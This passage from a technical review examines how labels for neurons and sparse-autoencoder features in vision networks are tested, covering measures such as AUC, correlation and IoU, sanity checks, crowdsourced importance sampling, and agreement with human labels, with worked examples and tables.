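Karantzas and colleagues also found that such a neuron's least activating photographs resembled one another about as much as its most activating ones. In V4, a photograph's similarity to a neuron's most and least activating images together explained 23% of the variation in the neuron's predicted response. Replacing either image with a random photograph made the prediction worse.

When a network sets an artificial unit's negative values to zero, the unit has the same limitation as a nearly silent neuron. If a tool sorts images by the final activation, the bottom of the ranking may be thousands of images tied at zero, in no particular order. Sorting by the value before negatives are set to zero could reveal whether the lowest-ranked images share a theme.

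### Imperfect interventions

Pasting a patch into a photograph only roughly approximates adding a concept while keeping everything else fixed, because the patch covers whatever was in the corner and brings its own background and edges. Hesse and colleagues accept this, and note that removing a concept is no cleaner because something has to fill the gap. They say these approximations did not affect their findings, and they checked this on the two tasks where they knew the right way to add the concept. In the green-pixel network, adding a green pixel as in the training data lowered the output to −0.11, and so did pasting in a patch. For the skin lesions, adding the original kind of coloured patch lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting lowered it to −0.98.

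Pasting got the direction right both times but exaggerated the second effect by more than a third. The researchers had also planted the suppressing concept in both tasks, so they knew the correct answer. Nobody knows it for an ImageNet channel, where a least-activating patch may contain several things, any of which could be suppressing the channel. Pasting the Leonberger's snout, its fur and the grass behind it separately would narrow down the cause.

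Attribution maps only estimate what an intervention would do, because making them doesn't change the image. Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative value doesn't guarantee an encoded absence. In their results, the average negative attribution on malignant images was 927 before they added a coloured patch and 1,469 afterwards, so most of the negative signal was not due to the patch. They therefore combine attribution with a search for the least-activating images, and treat agreement between the two as stronger evidence.

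Han and colleagues' insertion test measures real activations, but on mostly blank images, which are not part of a network's training data. AttnLRP also recovered activations better than the three other attribution methods they tried, so a researcher who used a different method could have drawn a different map for the same feature. For a feature like "Despair", replacing the pills with a similar scatter of sweets in an otherwise unchanged photograph would test the map without a blank background and also show whether "pills" is the right word.

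## When tests disagree about the same label

A label can pass one test and fail another even when both tests work properly. For example, LINE's labels had high AUCs but almost no correlation with the activations on real photographs. An example small enough to calculate by hand shows how this can happen.

### One unit, three labels

In this invented example, a probe dataset has 1,000 images. A unit's activation is 10 on the 10 snow scenes, 4 on the 200 photographs of dogs, and 0 on the other 790 images. No photograph shows both a dog and snow. For each of three possible labels, the table gives the share of the top 10 images that fit the label, the AUC for separating images that fit it from all others, and the label's correlation with the activation.

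| Label | Fit with top 10 images | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snow" | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "dog" | 0% | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| "snow or dog" | 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The AUC of "dog" is so high because only the 10 snow scenes, out of 800 images without a dog, activate the unit more than a dog does. That gives 790/800, or 0.99. To calculate a correlation, let the label be 1 on the images it fits and 0 on the others:

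correlation = (mean of activation × label − mean activation × mean label) / (SD of activation × SD of label)

The mean activation is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 1.84. The correlation for "snow" is (0.1 − 0.9 × 0.01)/(1.84 × 0.0995), or 0.50.

"Snow" fits the top images perfectly, while "dog" doesn't fit them at all. "Snow" also has a higher AUC, but the difference is too small to matter in practice. "Dog" has a much higher correlation because dogs account for 800 of the 900 points of activation in the dataset. "Snow or dog" ranks first or ties for first on every measure, although it leaves out that snow activates the unit more strongly.

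### Sanity checks for the measures

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 such measures, covering evaluations from 19 studies, into one form. Each measure compares a list of the unit's activations on every probe image with a list of whether the labelled concept is present in each image, according to annotators, a model, or the prompt that generated the image. For example, raters who judge whether a label matches the top images are estimating the share of strongly activating images that show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues call this share *recall* because they treat the activations as the truth and the concept list as the prediction. Dalal and colleagues would call it *precision* because they treat the two lists the other way round.

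The researchers then ran two sanity checks on the measures, starting from labels that fit their units well:

- **Missing labels.** Delete the concept from a random half of the images that contain it, as if the label were too narrow.
- **Extra labels.** Add the concept to random other images until twice as many images have it, as if the label were too broad.

A good measure should give a lower score after either change. The researchers counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the checks on real units and on simulated ones that fire exactly when the concept is present. To pass, a measure had to show this drop more than 90% of the time in every version.

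A hypothetical perfect goldfinch detector shows why some measures fail. Its activation is 1 on the 50 goldfinch images in a set of 50,000 and 0 on the rest.

| Measure | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top 50 images that fit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Extra labels don't affect the share of top images that fit, because the extra images are further down the ranking. Missing labels hardly affect the AUC, because the 25 unlabelled goldfinches are a tiny part of the 49,975 control images.

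The results on real units follow the same pattern. The next table shows how often the score fell, averaged over several vision and language settings.

| Measure | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strongly activating images that fit | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of labelled images that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
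| Correlation on top and random images only | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five measures passed every version: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines the shares in the first two rows), and AUPRC, which is similar to AUC but designed for rare concepts. Most of the other measures' failures happened because concepts were rare. In the simulations, every measure except the share of strongly activating images detected extra labels when a concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, but most object labels are much rarer than that.

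It is hard to use a better measure in tests with generated images. These tests count every control photograph as lacking the concept, though some will contain it. A measure that ignores these missing image labels is therefore sensible, but it can't reveal that a neuron's label is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining such a test with human judgements of the strongly activating images, or having a model check every image for the concept.

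They also tested which measures score a correct label above incorrect ones, using units with known labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, CoSy's AUC 0.76, and the share of strongly activating images 0.67. Cosine similarity's high score is surprising because it did badly in CLIP-Dissect's comparison. This is most likely because CLIP-Dissect used CLIP's graded match scores, whereas this comparison used dataset labels or another model's estimates. If so, a measure that works well with one source of labels may work badly with another. Cosine similarity also changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations, which is a reason to prefer correlation.

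A reliable measure must pass both checks, as the researchers say, but a measure that passes both can still be unreliable. Suppose birds and feeders always appear together in the probe images. The lists for "bird" and "feeder" are then identical, so all 18 measures must give the two labels the same score. The researchers treat a spurious correlation as a label that is too broad, and say the extra-labels check covers this case. But the check can only do so if the probe dataset has some birds without feeders.

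A label from top images can be reasonable despite a low correlation. In the example with snow and dogs, "snow" accurately describes activations above 4, so someone who uses the unit only as an alarm at that level can safely ignore the dogs. Most tools present the label without this range, which makes it misleading.

### Asking people about more than the top images

Human studies usually ask raters only about top images, so they share that measure's weakness. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated the correlation from human judgements instead. Collecting judgements on every image is expensive. At $0.004 per judgement, having three people check all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one label costs $600.

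Checking a small random sample doesn't work either, since 90 random images would contain 0.09 goldfinches on average. The researchers therefore used *importance sampling*, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. A correlation is the average over all images of a product, the activation times the label, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. SigLIP guesses which images have a large product, and those images are more likely to be picked. The estimate is then

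estimated correlation = average over picked images of (p/q) × activation × label

Here p is an image's chance of being picked in a uniform random sample, and q is the chance it actually had. An image that was 100 times as likely to be picked as in a uniform sample counts for one hundredth as much. Weighting images this way reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images.

Raters also got about 13% of their judgements wrong in a trial. A rater with that error rate who checked all 50,000 images for goldfinches would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the judgements with a prior probability that the image contains the thing the raters were looking for. If the prior is 1% and two raters say yes, the probability rises to only 31%. It rises to 98% if SigLIP's estimate sets the prior at 50%. Using SigLIP's estimates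 as priors cut the number of judgements needed by another factor of about five.

Together, the two savings cut the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The $108,000 is evidently what simpler methods would have cost for similar accuracy, because having three raters check every image for all 1,000 labels would have cost $600,000.

Five tools produced those labels, each labelling 100 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in the last block of ViT-B/16. Linear Explanations could use only one concept per unit here. Two raters judged 90 images for each label. The table gives the average correlations, first with the same 1% prior for every image and then with SigLIP's priors.

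| Tool | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, 1% prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

The researchers conclude that Linear Explanations is clearly the best, probably because it is the only one of the five designed to fit the whole activation range. It comes first in every column, but SigLIP helped to write its labels, choose the images and set the priors in two of the columns. With the 1% prior, its lead over the runner-up is only 0.02 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on ViT-B/16, and the individual scores have standard errors of 0.011 to 0.018. Such small gaps are fairly weak evidence for a ranking, although a unit-by-unit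 comparison might be more precise. The study also evaluated the labels on the same ImageNet images that most of the tools had used for labelling, which the group advises against in its own framework.

MAIA's position is the most interesting result because its labels had done so well on newly generated images. The researchers suggest that tools built on large language models focus on strong activations, write labels that are too specific, and vary more in quality. Putting a bow tie on a dog can correctly show that bow ties activate a unit without testing its weaker responses to many other things. Raters without specialist knowledge may also favour simple labels. Still, the low scores are a problem for every tool in the table, because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in activation.

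### Predicting SAE features from captions

SAE features are supposed to be easier to label than neurons, so one might expect their labels to predict activations better. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this by simulation. They trained three kinds of SAE on the patch activations of three vision transformers, using three datasets, which gave 27 combinations. For each feature they studied, the procedure was as follows:

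1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
2. Show a language model the captions and activations for five top images, and ask what makes the feature fire.
3. Give a language model that explanation and the captions for five other top images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

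The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending mostly on the kind of SAE. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, averaged 0.08 across the nine combinations of network and dataset. Standard SAEs averaged 0.26, and matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time, averaged 0.35. All of the SAEs reconstructed the original activations well, so good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee features that are easy to describe.

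As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions in one of the combinations, and the correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions did carry information about the features. But a low score may result from the captioning, because a caption can leave out the detail that a feature responds to. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell when this is the cause.

The scores are not comparable with the correlations from the crowdsourced study, because half of the images here came from the top of the ranking. Sampling top and random images also made correlation fail the extra-labels check, so labels that are too broad may have scored too well here. Many of the explanations did use rather generic words. Predicting each square separately probably reduces this problem, since a broad label must also predict the differences within an image.

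The researchers also compared the simulation scores with the *monosemanticity score*, which depends on how similar a feature's activating images are. The two scores didn't correlate strongly across the 27 combinations. The combination with the best simulation score, 0.43, had the second-lowest monosemanticity score. The two scores can differ because a feature could respond to one easily named thing, such as water, in photographs that otherwise look nothing alike.

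To check the simulation against people, 16 participants did a simpler version of the task for two features, which the language model had described as "branches" and "water". The participants' scores and the model's correlated at 0.62 across 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is too little evidence to treat the language model as a substitute for human judgement on other features.

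### Ten neurons with four scores each

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, gave ten neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP four separate scores, each between 0 and 1:

- *Selectivity* measures how well the neuron's activation separates images of the labelled concept from other images.
- *Causal impact* measures how far CLIP's numerical description of an image moves when the neuron is set to zero or doubled.
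- *Robustness* measures how stable the activation is when noise or other disturbances leave the concept recognisable.
- *Human recognisability* is the share of strongly activating images in which people name the concept. These include synthetic images designed to activate the neuron as much as possible.

*InterpScore* is the plain average of the four. The table shows half of the neurons.

| Label | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Recognisability | InterpScore |
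|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

Selectivity doesn't distinguish these ten neurons at all, partly because Bocini chose them for being selective. The other scores vary widely and don't rise together. The mushroom neuron has the lowest causal impact but high recognisability, while the fashion-model neuron has the highest causal impact but below-average recognisability. Across the ten, the correlation between causal impact and recognisability was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

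Bocini argues that combining several scores predicts human recognisability better than selectivity does. The average of the other three scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 with recognisability, but with ten neurons, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.347). Bocini also describes the Arabic-alphabet neuron as having zero causal impact, but the table in the thesis gives 0.207, slightly above the average for the ten neurons.

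Neither causal impact nor recognisability tests whether a label correctly describes the neuron's role. Causal impact measures how much CLIP's description changes, not in which direction, so a "puppies" neuron would score the same for moving the description towards "boat" as for moving it equally far towards "puppy". Recognisability depends heavily on the synthetic images. For a neuron labelled "Trump", people recognised him in about 65% of the images with noise and similar disturbances but in none of the synthetic ones. This could mean the neuron responds to something other than Trump, or only that synthetic images look strange.

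Averaging the scores also hides information people need to act on the results. The Arabic-alphabet and fashion-model neurons have similar InterpScores, but an engineer looking for a neuron that affects the output would prefer the fashion-model one. Bocini recommends reporting the individual scores alongside the average, and for most purposes the individual scores seem more useful.

### Agreement with human labels

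Researchers often settle disagreements by asking which label is closer to one that a person wrote. This treats the person as an expert on the neuron, but they may have seen only its top images, as MILAN's annotators did. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues add that many units have no single correct description, because they respond to several things or to a pattern with no name.

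Expert analyses are better evidence than quick descriptions, but they can be wrong or incomplete. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated agent's explanations with those in six published studies. All of the cases involve components of language models, such as attention heads. One study had labeled a head a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the published label would have scored lower, even though its conclusion was reasonable.

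Agreement can also come from memory. The language model behind the agent could recite the findings of one of the six studies without running any experiments. Its answers got much worse when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise, so memory wasn't the whole explanation. A vision agent could likewise recall published labels for neurons in well-known networks, though these experiments don't show that any does.

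People answer questions about images much more reliably than questions about neurons. A rater can look up whether a photograph contains a ground beetle, and other raters can check the answer. The crowdsourced study asked people about images, so it could estimate their error rate. For questions about the neuron itself, the better standards are units whose function is known in advance, such as final-layer units and MAIA's synthetic neurons, or measurements of what the neuron does.

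### Which result should count

When two tests check different claims, both results can be correct. A "bird" label that passes a removal test and fails an ablation test can stay in a catalogue of what units respond to, but someone who wants to edit the network should look for other units.

If two tests address the same claim, the one that a wrong label would probably have failed is more informative. If a unit that responds to all animals is labeled "goldfinch", the result of replacing the goldfinch in an image with a dog should therefore count for more than a high AUC. A failed test needs to be checked just as carefully, because a poor image generator or raters who don't know the word can make a correct label look wrong.

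When tests disagree, the best response is often to rewrite the label. If "snow" passes at the top of a unit's activation range but fails across the whole range, the label could become "snow when strongly active, dogs when moderately active". The new label needs its own tests, preferably on images that weren't used to write it.

The table uses the label "bird" to match each kind of claim with a test that could refute it.

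| Claim | Test | Result that would refute the claim | Result that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Association:** the unit fires when a bird is present, and only then | Record activations on varied photographs with and without birds, across the whole activation range | Many birds leave the unit inactive, or it often fires without a bird | Ablating the unit changes nothing |
| **Cause of the activation:** the bird makes the unit fire | Add, remove or replace the bird, and make a control edit of similar size | The activation changes no more than it does after the control edit | The unit also fires for other things |
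| **Effect on the output:** the network uses the unit to recognise birds | Change the unit's activation on bird photographs and measure the scores for bird classes | The scores stay the same, even when units that could compensate are already off | Accuracy averaged over all classes stays the same |
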